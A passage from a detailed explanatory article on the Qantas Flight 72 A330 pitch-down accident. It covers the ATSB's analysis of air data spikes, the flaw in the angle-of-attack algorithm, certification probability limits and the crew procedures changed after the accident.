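The main evidence against a particle strike is that one unit failed twice. Strikes are random, and the ATSB cites an estimate of only one effect per 75,000 operating hours for comparable memory. It says the real interval could be 10 to 100 times shorter. Neutron levels were normal on all three flights. But chips vary in sensitivity, by a factor of two or three within a batch and up to ten between batches, and an earlier strike can make a chip more vulnerable. Strikes in several different places might also produce the same failure.

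An experiment could have helped to settle whether a particle caused the data spikes. In 2005, while investigating dozing, the manufacturer exposed units of this model to an intense neutron beam. None produced data spikes, but only one test run used the older type of processor module, and the beam's neutrons were at the lower end of the relevant energy range. Experts advised the ATSB to test the units that had failed in a beam with a wider range of energies. Airbus and Northrop Grumman did not think this was worthwhile. They argued that earlier tests had already shown some susceptibility, that suitable facilities were hard to access, and that a more common failure would probably freeze the unit before data spikes could appear. Northrop Grumman did a theoretical analysis instead, but it covered only simple upsets and could not show whether a particle was the cause.

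As a result, the ATSB neither accepted nor rejected a particle strike. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, wrongly says that the ATSB considered one extremely unlikely. The ATSB used that phrase for the much narrower case of two separate particles affecting the same transistor in one unit.

Particle strikes came under scrutiny again after a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising on autopilot pitched down and lost about 100 feet on 30 October 2025. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial website that republishes US accident records, lists 22 minor injuries. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, the event lasted four to five seconds, and control was probably passing from one flight control computer to another at the time.

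*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that Airbus determined a recent software release had made one type of flight control computer susceptible to single event upsets. Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, and regulators issued emergency orders the same day. By SIDC's count, about 6,000 aircraft needed changes. Airbus spoke of intense solar radiation, but SIDC notes that no solar particle storm was under way and considers a cosmic ray more likely.

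The US investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. He suspects that the new software included a function that the computer's other channels did not cross-check. He explains that redundancy is the main defence against upsets in aircraft systems. If three channels make the same calculation and a particle corrupts one of them, the other two can outvote it.

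## Why did three independent sensors not stop one false signal?

Comparing the three sensors stopped the false signal nearly every time. The flight data recorder logged the first false angle of attack at 04:40:34, almost two minutes before the first dive, and the primary computers filtered out that spike and many more. According to the ATSB's first interim report, false values got past the filter only twice during the flight. Both times they got through because of a gap in the rule for returning to live data after a spike. When it returned to live data, each computer took one reading without comparing it with the other sensors, and that reading was false.

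### Why the computers did not use the middle value

The primary computers received three values of most quantities, one from each ADIRU, and normally used the median, or middle value. A single wrong value, however large, has little effect on the median. When one unit sent 50.6 degrees and the other two sent about 2.3, the median was about 2.3, and the aircraft would have kept flying normally if the computers had used it.

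Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because of where the sensor vanes are mounted. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the nose, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. Although the three ADIRUs worked independently of each other, sensors 2 and 3 measured almost the same air. In a sideslip, when the aircraft moves slightly sideways through the air, these two sensors can be wrong together by a similar amount. If the true angle is 3 degrees, sensor 1 reads 3, and sensors 2 and 3 both read 6, then the median is 6, and a rule that discards whichever reading strays from the median would discard the only correct one.

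The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side. In the example this gives 4.5 degrees, which halves the error. But a false value from either sensor enters the average at half its size, whereas a median would have excluded it. Sensor 3 was normally used only to check the other two, so the same spikes from the third ADIRU would not have moved the elevators.

### The algorithm step by step

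Airbus surrounded the average with several safeguards. Each primary computer ran the following steps, and its command and monitor channels ran them separately:

1. Ignore any value that an ADIRU has flagged as invalid.
2. Compare each unit's angle of attack with the median of all three, 25 times a second.
3. If one unit's value stays further from the median than a set threshold for more than 1 second, reject that unit's air data part for the rest of the flight.
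4. While sensors 1 and 2 both stay close enough to the median, use their average as the working angle, and limit how fast that angle can change.
5. If sensor 1 or sensor 2 strays too far from the median, stop using the current values and keep the last good working angle for 1.2 seconds. This is the memorisation period.
6. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take the current average of sensors 1 and 2 as the new working angle. For this one sample, apply neither the rate limit nor the comparison with the median.
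7. Go back to step 4.

A large deviation started the 1-second count in step 3 and the memorisation period in step 5 at the same moment. If the fault lasted the full second, the computer rejected the faulty unit before the memorisation period ended, and when that period ended it averaged the two remaining sensors. If the false value lasted less than a second, the unit stayed in use.

Step 6 in effect lowered the risk that the protection would fail to activate when needed, but left some risk that it would activate falsely. Airbus told the ATSB that 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could rely on a stored angle of attack in dynamic manoeuvres. If a pilot pulls up hard, the real angle can rise quickly, and a computer using an old value would not act against the stall. The computers therefore had to take in a current value after 1.2 seconds, and could not start a second memorisation period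 until they had. A rate limit on that sample would also have slowed the return to the true angle.

As the ATSB describes it, the algorithm also kept no count of past spikes, so it treated a unit that had already sent dozens of short spikes the same as one that had just sent its first. All three primary computers logged a problem with the first unit's air data at 04:40, at least a minute before the dive, but these records were for maintenance staff. Even if a computer had rejected the unit under step 3, the crew would not have seen a warning or caution.

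### Four kinds of false input

The ATSB's final report describes how the algorithm handled typical patterns of false data, including one that Airbus identified only after the accident. In each of the four below, sensor 1 misbehaves and sensors 2 and 3 are correct:

| Pattern from sensor 1 | What the computer does | Effect on the working angle |
|---|---|---|
| Step: the value jumps and stays wrong | Stores the last good angle, rejects the unit after 1 second, then averages sensors 2 and 3 | None |
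| Runaway: the value drifts steadily away | Includes the drift in the average until it reaches the threshold, then acts as for a step | Brief and minor |
| Several short spikes within 1.2 seconds | Stores the last good angle at the first spike, ignores the rest, then returns to correct live values | None |
| Two short spikes, the second present 1.2 seconds after the start of the first | Stores the last good angle at the first spike, then accepts the second as the new working angle | Large, and it outlasts the spike |

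A step smaller than the threshold would go uncorrected, but its effect would be constant and very small.

Only the fourth pattern gets through. The first spike has to end within a second, or the computer rejects the unit, and a second spike has to be under way at the moment the memorisation period ends. The computer then accepts the false sample and returns to its normal mode. Because the second spike is already in progress, it does not start another memorisation period, and its false values go into the average for as long as it lasts.

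At 25 samples a second, a memorisation period covers about 30 samples, and only the last goes unchecked. The chance of a false value falling on that sample is small in any one period, but it adds up when a unit keeps sending spikes. Between 04:40:34 and 04:52:37 the flight data recorder took about 720 samples from sensor 1, one a second, and 29 of them were 50.6 degrees, so the false value was present about 4% of the time. If the spikes came at random, about one memorisation period in 25 would have ended on a false value. If a typical spike lasted half a second, there were about 60 spikes in those 12 minutes, and two or three such periods would be expected.

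This is a rough calculation from the ATSB's counts, not a finding of the investigation. The flight in September 2006 is a reason not to rely on it, because the same unit set off false stall warnings for half an hour then without any reported effect on the flight path. The spikes must have been rarer or shorter on that flight, or not random. The ATSB knows of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its four-engined sister, the A340, which used the same algorithm. Airbus told investigators that angle-of-attack spikes occurred on many flights, but usually only a very small number per flight. The estimate still suggests that the extremely rare event was an ADIRU sending dozens of spikes, and that a badly timed pair was unsurprising once that happened.

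The algorithm had a second weak point, which played no part on Flight 72. If two units sent similar false values at the same time, the computers would reject the correct unit and average the two wrong ones. Airbus knew of this case when it developed the aircraft but considered it extremely improbable. Using the median would not have helped, because it would have been one of the two wrong values.

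### Reconstructing the first pitch-down

No recorder captured both of the spikes that caused the first dive. The flight data recorder stored the angle of attack only once a second and did not store the primary computers' pitch commands. It shows one spike of 50.6 degrees at 04:42:26, a second before the dive began. The rest of the account comes from simulations that Airbus ran for the investigation, using an engineering tool from the aircraft's development.

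Airbus first ran a simulation using the recorded elevator movements. These were enough to explain how the aircraft moved, which ruled out turbulence. It then ran the simulation with the pilots' recorded sidestick movements. These could not produce the elevator movements at the start of the dive, so something else had commanded the elevators.

The third simulation tested the two-spike pattern. The working angle before the first spike was 2.3 degrees, so the computer stored that value. When the memorisation period ended during the second spike, the computer averaged the false reading from sensor 1 with the correct reading from sensor 2:

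(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

Airbus varied how long the second spike continued after this moment and found that the results matched the recorded elevator movements at about 400 milliseconds. The second spike therefore lasted at least that long, or six or more false values in a row at the ADIRU's rate of 16 values a second. It also lasted less than a second, because otherwise the computers would have rejected the unit and recorded a fault.

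Put together, the reconstruction runs as follows:

| Time from start of first spike | Sensor 1 | Working angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Jumps to 50.6° | Stored at 2.3° |
| Before 1.0 s | Returns to normal | Stored at 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | At 50.6° again | Jumps to about 26° |
| 1.6 s | Returns to normal | Starts to fall at a limited rate |
| About 3.0 s | Normal | Drops below the threshold, and the sidestick works again |

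A working angle of attack of 26 degrees is far outside the A330's normal range of 1 to 10 degrees, and it triggered both functions that can push the nose down. Another simulation confirmed that high angle-of-attack protection contributed 4 degrees of elevator movement and anti pitch-up compensation contributed 6, producing the 10 degrees shown on the recorder.

According to Airbus, both functions stayed active for as long as the working angle was above the threshold, about 1.8 seconds. The spike accounts for only the first 0.4 seconds. For the remaining 1.4 seconds, sensor 1 was sending correct values again, but the computers held the nose down because the rate limit let the working angle fall only gradually. The rate limit was meant to stop false values from having a sudden effect, but it did not apply when this false value came in, and then it slowed the value's removal. By the time Sullivan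 pulled back on the sidestick, the three sensors probably agreed.

The evidence for this sequence is indirect but fairly strong. Airbus had to adjust the length of the second spike to fit the recorded elevator movement, so that match alone would prove little. But the size of the movement was close to the sum of what the two functions could command, and the computers' logic also explains the faults they reported during the dive.

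### Reconstructing the second pitch-down

The computer faults matter for the second dive because they changed which computer was in charge and, in the end, which protections were available. The ATSB's sequence is:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Master computer | Computer moving the elevators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:42:27 | First dive begins | Primary 1 | Primary 1 |
| 04:42:29 | Primary 1 loses elevator control | Primary 3 | Primary 2 |
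| 04:42:30 | Primary 3 drops out | Primary 2 | Primary 2 |
| 04:44:31 | Crew resets primary 3 | Primary 2 | Primary 2 |
| 04:45:08 | Second dive begins | Primary 2 | Primary 2 |
| 04:45:09 | Primary 2 loses elevator control | Primary 3 | Secondary 1 |
| 04:45:10 | Primary 3 drops out again, and alternate law begins | Primary 1 | Secondary 1 |

Each fault came from a slight difference in timing between a computer's two channels, which do not run on a common clock. One channel's working angle of attack jumped to 26 degrees slightly before the other's, and the two values stayed out of step as they fell back. In primary 1 and later in primary 2, the monitor channel detected that the elevators were not in the position it had calculated. Primary 3 cannot move the elevators itself, so the slower check, which compares the two channels' orders, triggered its fault.

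The checks inside the computers responded only after the elevators had started to move, and they responded to a mismatch between two channels that were both using false data.

When primary 3 dropped out for the second time, only primary 1 was left to act as master. It had already lost control of the elevators, so it could not be master in normal law, and the system changed to alternate law.

Airbus could not reproduce the second dive with a single memorisation period, whatever size and length of spike it tried. A match required at least four spikes in quick succession, two memorisation periods, and a change to alternate law at about the time of the fourth spike. After that change, only anti pitch-up compensation was available, with its 6 degrees of elevator, and the recorded maximum was 5.4 degrees. The figure of 2.8 seconds without sidestick control also comes from this reconstruction. The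 ATSB describes the event as two pitch-down commands very close together.

This account is less certain than the one for the first dive because more of its details can be adjusted to fit the data. One of its four spikes is 16.9 degrees, a value the flight data recorder did not register until 05:11:57, almost 27 minutes later. The value could still have occurred earlier, between two samples. The account does explain why the second dive was weaker than the first, and the recorder shows the change to alternate law that it requires.

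### When a larger error would have done less harm

The first dive might have been gentler if the false readings had been higher. The computers left normal law, which turned off high angle-of-attack protection, whenever the working angle went outside a range of -10 to +30 degrees. The false working angle of 26 degrees fell just inside that range. The ATSB notes that an angle above 30 would have removed one of the two nose-down functions.

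With sensor 2 at 2.3 degrees, the average would have passed 30 if sensor 1 had read more than 57.7 degrees, about 7 degrees above the actual spike. The ATSB does not work out this threshold, but it follows from the averaging formula. Above that reading, the elevators could have moved by at most 6 degrees, instead of the 10 they actually moved. Judging by the second dive, in which they moved by about 6 degrees, unbelted passengers near the middle of the cabin would have become almost weightless, but the aircraft would not have dropped away from them nearly as hard.

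The 30-degree limit was in effect a crude test of whether the angle was believable, but the computers applied it only after averaging the false reading with a correct one, which cut the false value roughly in half. If they had applied the limit to each sensor separately, a reading of 50.6 degrees would have failed the test.

The mislabelling described earlier also could not have produced a reading large enough to fail. An altitude read as an angle of attack gives 1 degree for about every 728 feet, so a reading of 57.7 degrees would require an altitude of about 42,000 feet. Even at 41,000 feet, where the same aircraft was cruising when the unit failed in September 2006, the false reading would have been 56.3 degrees and the average 29.3, still too low to fail. These numbers are also calculated from the ATSB's figures and assume the same true angle of 2.3 degrees.

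If the first spike before either dive had lasted more than a second, the computers would also have rejected the first unit's air data part for the rest of the flight, and no later spike from that unit could have reached the elevators.

### How much worse could it have been?

According to Airbus, the first dive was close to the worst that this flaw could cause, because high angle-of-attack protection and anti pitch-up compensation were acting at nearly their full combined authority. Anti pitch-up compensation could not activate on the final approach or in the first part of the climb. High angle-of-attack protection had a 2-second delay below 500 feet, and the aircraft did not pitch down when Airbus simulated the first dive's angle-of-attack values below that height.

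Just above 500 feet the protection could still act at once, so Airbus also simulated a false activation there at a typical approach speed. Without any response from the pilots, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet. When the pilots responded, it lost much less, and they recovered easily. However, the pilots in these tests were not coping with a stream of false warnings after two unexplained dives.

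More dives were also unlikely. Each dive caused faults in the primary computers, and the ATSB expected two dives to be enough to put the aircraft into alternate law. On Flight 72, alternate law left anti pitch-up compensation as the only function that could still respond to a false angle of attack. A third dive, of the milder kind, remained possible until about 05:03, when the descending aircraft slowed below Mach 0.65, the minimum speed for that function. For the last half hour of the flight, neither function could push the nose down, but the crew did not know this.

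## Why did design and certification not find the flaw?

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing a different one. The company wanted the A330 and A340 to share as much as possible with the A320, certified in 1988, so it took the first version of the angle-of-attack algorithm from that aircraft. This version had no memorisation period. According to the ATSB, Airbus reviewed, simulated and assessed it along with the rest of the flight control system and found no reason to change it.

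The flaw came from Airbus's redesign of the algorithm after an A340 test flight in December 1991. On that flight, the two vanes on the right of the nose were briefly wrong together while the one on the left was right, and the computers rejected the air data part that was sending the correct angle. The new version introduced the memorisation period and, with it, the unchecked sample that let in the false angles on Flight 72.

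The A320 kept its own algorithm, and the ATSB found that the data spikes would not have affected it significantly. The version that Airbus discarded would therefore probably have handled the data from Flight 72's faulty unit better than its replacement did.

Airbus finished its preliminary safety assessment of the flight controls in June 1991, six months before the test flight. It also assessed, simulated and tested the new algorithm, and completed the final assessment, more than 2,000 pages long, in November 1992. Regulators probably never discussed the change with Airbus at the time. Authorities normally saw only the final design. EASA, which took over aircraft certification in Europe in 2003, told the ATSB that an authority would not usually look closely at such a change unless a known or high-profile problem had prompted it.

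### How rare a failure has to be

Regulators did not ask Airbus to rule out every dangerous failure. The European rule, which matched the American one, required failures to be rarer the worse their effects, and the guidance to it set four levels:

| Effect | Meaning | Allowed rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew; no injuries | No set limit; may exceed 1 in 100,000 |
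| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, a crew less able to cope, or injuries | Up to 1 in 100,000 ("remote") |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too stressed or busy to rely on, or serious injury or death for a relatively small share of those on board | Up to 1 in 10 million ("extremely remote") |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, deaths, or both | Less than 1 in a billion ("extremely improbable") |

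John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) where the limit of one in a billion came from. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, so dividing the one per 10 million among them gives each a limit of one per billion hours.

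A second derivation gives the same figure, assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft that flies about 10 million hours in its lifetime. Modern fleets fly far more, and the A330 and A340 had already passed 28 million hours by the end of 2009.

Besides setting probability limits, the certification rules did not allow any single failure to have a catastrophic effect, however unlikely the failure was. This restriction did not cover hazardous effects, which a single failure could cause if it was rare enough.

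Regulators did not assign software a failure rate because, according to the US guidance of 1988, nobody could feasibly estimate how many errors remained in a finished program. They asked instead for a more disciplined development process. The standard for that process, DO-178A, had three levels, and the flight control computers and the ADIRU both had to meet the strictest. DO-178A warned that software discipline might not be enough for full-authority fly-by-wire systems and that designers might need other safeguards within the system.

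### The dive that Airbus had foreseen

To show that a design meets the allowed rates, manufacturers first do a functional hazard assessment, which lists each function of a system, the ways it could go wrong and how bad each would be. For each dangerous condition, analysts then draw a fault tree. They work backwards from the condition to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and often calculate its overall probability.

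Failure mode and effects analysis works from the bottom up. An equipment maker lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the whole unit. The failure rates from this analysis are then used in the fault tree.

Airbus's final assessment listed four ways in which angle-of-attack data could go wrong in the primary computers: loss of the data, loss of redundancy, a value that was too low and a value that was too high. It listed three possible consequences of a value that was too high, including a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew".

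That is essentially what happened to Flight 72 sixteen years later. Airbus had used engineering judgement to rate the condition hazardous, so the regulations allowed it to occur up to once in 10 million flight hours. Airbus told the ATSB that it had aimed for the stricter limit for catastrophic conditions, less than once in a billion flight hours.

The analysts found only one way this condition could occur, which was for two air data parts to send wrong angles at the same time. Using the equipment makers' failure rates, they calculated that the probability of this was below one in a billion per hour. Airbus had known about this possibility since the A320.

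An event that requires two independent failures has a very low probability. Northrop Grumman, which made Flight 72's ADIRUs, estimated that one unit would send an arbitrary false angle of attack, without detecting the error, 0.11 times per million hours. If two units failed independently at that rate, both would start failing in the same hour about once every 80 trillion hours. This illustrative calculation uses Northrop Grumman's estimate and is not Airbus's own.

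The entry for the condition mentioned only high angle-of-attack protection and left out anti pitch-up compensation, which contributed more to the first dive. Airbus told the ATSB that the same condition triggered both functions and that naming the omitted one would not have changed the rating.

Airbus had identified the hazard and set a strict target for it, but its list of causes was incomplete. A fault tree estimates a hazard's probability only from the causes included in it, so an omitted cause adds nothing to the estimate.

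### Why the single-unit route was missing

Part of the reason is that the supplier's failure analysis, which Northrop Grumman issued in September 1992, listed no failure that produced frequent data spikes. The company's engineers took failure rates for capacitors, memory chips and other parts from a standard US military handbook and worked out how each failure would affect the unit. Like most such analyses, theirs covered only hardware failures, one at a time.

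Airbus had also asked for the rates of ten kinds of bad output for each of 53 quantities. One kind was "indeterminate output", meaning the unit might send any value. Data spikes fit that description, but so do many other faults. Only a fault that came and went many times in a flight could trigger the flaw in the algorithm, and neither Airbus's specification nor the supplier's discussion dealt with such faults.

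The estimate of 0.11 per million hours was for this kind of output. At that rate, the two units that fed the average angle of attack would have produced about six undetected cases in the fleet's 28 million hours. This rough calculation treats every aircraft as if it carried this model of unit, but it suggests that false angles from one unit, marked as valid, were to be expected during the life of the fleet.

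Safety therefore depended on the algorithm coping with a single bad unit, and Airbus believed it could. The company told the ATSB that it had considered single-unit faults, including spikes and a steadily drifting angle, and had concluded that the algorithm could handle all of them. The ATSB found no evidence that Airbus had stated this assumption formally in the assessment or the specification, but doubted that doing so would have led to more analysis or tests, because Airbus thought it had already covered the point.

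Airbus had never seen more than a few spikes on any one flight. The ADIRU was a new model with little service history, and another ADIRU manufacturer told the ATSB that it had not seen repeated spikes either.

Airbus engineers wrote the functional requirements in a formal graphical language and generated much of the code from them automatically. This reduced the risk that programmers would misread the requirements, but any mistake in the requirements, such as this flaw, went straight into both the code and the simulators that Airbus used for testing.

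The test simulators had several hundred inputs, and engineers could inject any values they chose. After the redesign, Airbus tested the situation from the 1991 flight and repeated its earlier tests to check that the change had broken nothing else. The ATSB thought that nobody would realistically have tested two angle-of-attack spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected a problem.

Testing every pattern of sensor error was not possible. A memorisation period covers about 30 samples, and if one sensor can be right or wrong at each of them, there are more than a billion patterns, even if the size of the error is fixed and no other sensor is involved. But most of these patterns are equivalent. The result depends on whether the sensor is wrong when the algorithm leaves its normal mode, whether the sensor recovers within a second, and whether it is wrong again when the algorithm returns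 to that mode.

The ATSB concluded that Airbus could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining the effect of all types of input values in each mode, especially at the transitions between modes. Doing this for a whole flight control system would be a very large task, but the ATSB considered it more justifiable for a small change or a safety-critical function. It could not determine how much of this examination Airbus had done, because too little information was available almost 20 years later.

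The most convincing explanation seems to be that designers had little warning about repeated data spikes, although this explanation benefits from hindsight. The ATSB reviewed a sample of guidance manuals and checklists for designers of safety-critical systems. Many stressed checking input values, and some mentioned intermittent faults, but none appeared to mention repeated spikes. The ATSB also judged Airbus's safety assessment consistent with industry standards of the time.

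The investigators also found studies suggesting that experienced designers often stay with their first workable solution, and that reviewers find it relatively hard to notice something missing from a colleague's work. But hardly anyone had studied how engineers and safety analysts review a design for hazards, even though the industry had studied pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics extensively. The ATSB listed this lack of research as a safety issue.

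### Did one accident in 28 million hours meet the standard?

The certification requirement allows a hazardous condition to occur up to 10 times per 100 million flight hours. The ATSB concluded that the A330 and A340 had met this requirement in service. Flight 72 was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million. The ATSB counted the flight as a single case, although the aircraft pitched down twice.

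One event is very little evidence for a rate. If such events occur at random at a constant rate, one event in 28 million hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number between 0.025 and 5.6, or roughly 1 in a billion to 2 in 10 million per hour. The top of this range is twice the allowed rate, and the bottom is about the limit for catastrophic conditions. This calculation is not the ATSB's.

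The record is therefore consistent with the requirement but does not establish that the aircraft met it. If the true rate had been exactly the limit of 1 in 10 million, the expected number of such events would have been 2.8, with a 23% chance of seeing one or none. The evidence against Airbus's own target of 1 in a billion is stronger, because at that rate the chance of even one event in those hours would have been under 3%.

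The estimated rate also depends on which flight hours are counted. By the end of 2008, about 44% of the fleet carried the ADIRU model that failed, and nobody has reported such spikes from any other model. If only those aircraft were at risk, and their share of the fleet had been the same throughout, the exposure was about 12 million hours and the estimated rate about 8 per 100 million hours, just inside the limit. The ATSB's figure follows the usual certification method, which averages over all aircraft of a type, but passengers on aircraft with this model faced a higher risk than that average implies.

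The main reply to these doubts is that the first dive was close to the worst that the flaw could cause. The ATSB added that more passengers would have had their belts fastened during climb or descent. It thought injuries could have been worse if the cabin crew had been using service carts or if the pilots had overreacted, but that the flaw was very unlikely to have been able to cause the loss of the aircraft or many deaths.

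The finding depends heavily on the hazardous rating. If the condition had been rated catastrophic, a rate of 3.6 per 100 million hours would have been about 36 times the limit. The design would also have broken the single-failure rule, because one failed unit could cause the condition. Airbus and EASA reviewed the rating after the accident and confirmed it as hazardous. The injuries fit that definition, since 12 of the 315 people on board were seriously hurt. The ATSB still called the flaw "very undesirable" and classed it as a significant safety issue, meaning it expected Airbus to act.

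### Correct software and wrong requirements

The flight control computers behaved as specified. In Rushby's terms, their software was correct, since it met its written requirements, but it was not perfect, because perfect software will never cause a safety failure however long it is in use. Judging whether software is perfect means comparing it with the requirements as they should have been.

Rushby argues that nearly all failures of flight software come from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. He bases this on incident reports and anecdotal evidence, because companies do not publish their internal data. According to the ATSB, experts widely agree that software-related accidents usually result from wrong requirements. When Rushby wrote, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, and Flight 72 was the only event he cited that counted as an accident.

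That record has changed since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes the crashes to failures of safety culture, requirements and independent verification rather than to a coding error as such, which fits Rushby's pattern.

His distinction also exposes a gap in certification. Regulators set limits on how often a system may fail, but for software they ask only for evidence of correctness, and for more of it when a failure would be worse. Rushby connects the two with an inequality:

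P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so it must rely entirely on showing that the software is perfect. Rushby doubts that the strictest software process leaves only a one-in-a-billion chance of imperfection, as the lack of crashes might suggest, because the software involved in known incidents had flown far less than a billion hours. He suggests that the true failure rate may be about 1 in 10 million per hour, or worse. If system testing keeps the chance that imperfect software fails below 1 in 1,000, the process may leave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software is imperfect. Rushby presents these figures as plausible orders of magnitude, not measurements.

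The ATSB cites Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, who argues that users of fault trees concentrate on calculating probabilities, whereas most errors in hazard analysis come from failing to foresee how a hazard could arise. Other researchers it cites add that different engineers often draw substantially different trees for the same system. Airbus's assessment is a clear example of Leveson's point. Its figure of less than one in a billion may have been right for the sequence of failures it considered, but the accident happened through a different sequence.

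Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as the result of unsafe control and not only of failed parts. Analysts map who or what controls each process and the information each controller has about that process (its process model). They then list the control actions that would be dangerous in some circumstances and ask how each could happen. On Flight 72, the dangerous action was a nose-down command in normal cruise, and the angle of attack in the computer's process model was wrong by more than 20 degrees.

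In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) applied STPA to a wheel brake example from ARP4761, the industry's main safety assessment guide. They consider the guide's process limited in its effectiveness for modern aircraft with complex software. In *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), including Leveson, used STPA to analyse part of the warning system of a fly-by-wire Black Hawk helicopter. They found all the hazard causes identified in an independent conventional analysis, as well as others, including design flaws and human behaviour.

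The evidence for STPA comes largely from people who developed or promote it, and is based on the number of causes found rather than accidents prevented. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2014) thought that redoing a worked example was a standard way to compare methods but was wary of generalising from it. He agreed that the industry had to improve on its traditional methods.

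STPA might well have missed this flaw. Airbus had already done the equivalent of its first step by listing the dangerous command, but had not identified the scenario that could cause it. Although STPA prompts analysts to ask how a controller's inputs could be wrong, someone would still have had to think of two spikes and their timing.

Rushby favours automated tools, including model checkers, which search a model of the system for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. The ATSB was doubtful because the tools it reviewed started from known equipment failures, mostly simple and permanent ones. It thought they probably could not handle several false inputs a specific time apart.

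Whether an automated search would have found the flaw probably depends on which failures the engineers modelled. If they had modelled only the failures they knew of, it would have found nothing. If they had let one air data unit send any value at any moment and checked whether that could force a dive, the search would probably have found the two spikes, because the algorithm is so small.

The ATSB was less inclined than Rushby to blame the requirements themselves. The main one for the algorithm on this point was that the aircraft should behave acceptably if one of the three angles of attack ran away. A broader requirement to withstand any fault in a single unit might have changed nothing, since Airbus thought the design already did. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would have worked, but nobody would have written it without knowing of the danger. The ATSB therefore placed the problem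 in the evaluation of the design. Its lessons for designers include:

- Air data units and similar equipment can send many patterns of false data, including patterns that nobody has seen before.
- Failure mode and effects analysis cannot find every way in which complex equipment fails.
- For safety-critical functions, designers should, where practicable, consider different input values in every mode, and particularly during transitions between modes.
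- Built-in tests should check the result of each key stage of data processing.

### The standards since 1992

Airbus finished its assessment a month before the industry issued a new software standard, DO-178B. The standard called for developers to test how software responds to abnormal inputs and to determine how incoming data might fail, but gave no further guidance on what kinds of failure to consider. The main guides to developing and assessing aircraft systems, ARP4754 and ARP4761, followed in 1996. Airbus helped develop these documents.

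The standards body SAE International published revised versions of both guides on 20 December 2023. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development process, including validation, the check that the requirements themselves are right and complete. *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety assessment.

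ARP4761 alone was already 331 pages long before the revision. Members of the committee told Aerospace America, the magazine of a US aerospace society, that they wanted to clear up points that users had misread, help newcomers to the industry and make the two guides fit together. These aims are sensible, but they do not directly address the difficulty of foreseeing a failure that nobody has encountered.

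The FAA, the US regulator, updated its rules in August 2024 with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardises the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls. The accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), replaced the 1988 circular. The new guidance keeps the scale from minor to catastrophic, adds a level for no safety effect, and defines a catastrophic condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

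The FAA also states there that errors in requirements, design or implementation can cause failures but "are not considered to be failures". The agency addresses these errors through development assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting them, and recognises that techniques suited to simple systems may not cover complex ones. A mistake like Airbus's therefore still has no failure rate, and protection against it depends on the quality of the review.

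The guides allow other methods. SAE International says of its safety assessment process that "other processes may be equally effective", so a manufacturer could propose an analysis such as Leveson's alongside fault trees or in place of them. The manufacturer would still have to persuade the regulator that the analysis was good enough.

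## What was changed after the accident?

On 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident, Airbus sent a bulletin to operators of A330s with Northrop Grumman ADIRUs. If a message reported a fault in the inertial part of any unit, the crew had to switch off both that part and the same unit's air data part. Airbus could act long before anyone understood why the unit on Flight 72 had failed, because pilots could already switch off both parts. Operators of the A340 received similar bulletins.

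On Flight 72 the inertial fault message appeared as soon as the unit failed, but the message for the air data part came 33 minutes later, after both dives. Airbus was therefore using the inertial fault as a sign of an air data fault that the unit could not detect. If the air data part was healthy, the crew lost one of three sources of air data, which matters little in cruise.

### Three versions of the crew procedure

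Qantas passed the instruction to its A330 pilots the same day and added it to simulator sessions and route checks. European and Australian regulators made it compulsory a month later, and Airbus then had to revise it twice:

| Airbus bulletin | What the crew had to do after an inertial fault message | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2008 | Press the buttons that switch off the unit's inertial and air data parts | 20 November (Australia), 21 November (Europe) |
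| December 2008 | Press both buttons and, if their "OFF" lights stay dark, turn the unit's rotary selector to OFF | 22 December (Australia and Europe) |
| 4 January 2009 | Press both buttons and always turn the rotary selector to OFF | 19 January (Australia and Europe), 5 March (United States) |

Each unit has a rotary selector, a knob that cuts the unit's power when turned to OFF. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2008-0203-E* (2008) had told crews to leave it in its normal position. The December version came after reports that the lights had not lit when crews pressed the buttons, and after investigators found that another kind of failure sometimes affected the units. According to EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2009-0012-E* (2009), a third flight with data spikes then showed that a lit "OFF" light did not prove that the unit had stopped sending data.

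### The same fault on 27 December 2008

That flight was Qantas Flight 71 from Perth to Singapore, five days after the December version came into force. The aircraft was another A330, and the unit that failed was not the one from Flight 72, though it was the same model and again in the first position. The ATSB compiled this sequence from the recorders:

| Time after the fault began | Event |
|---|---|
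| 0 s | First false inertial values |
| 4 s | Autopilot disconnects |
| 28 s | Crew switches off the air data part |
| 1 min 29 s | Crew re-engages the autopilot |
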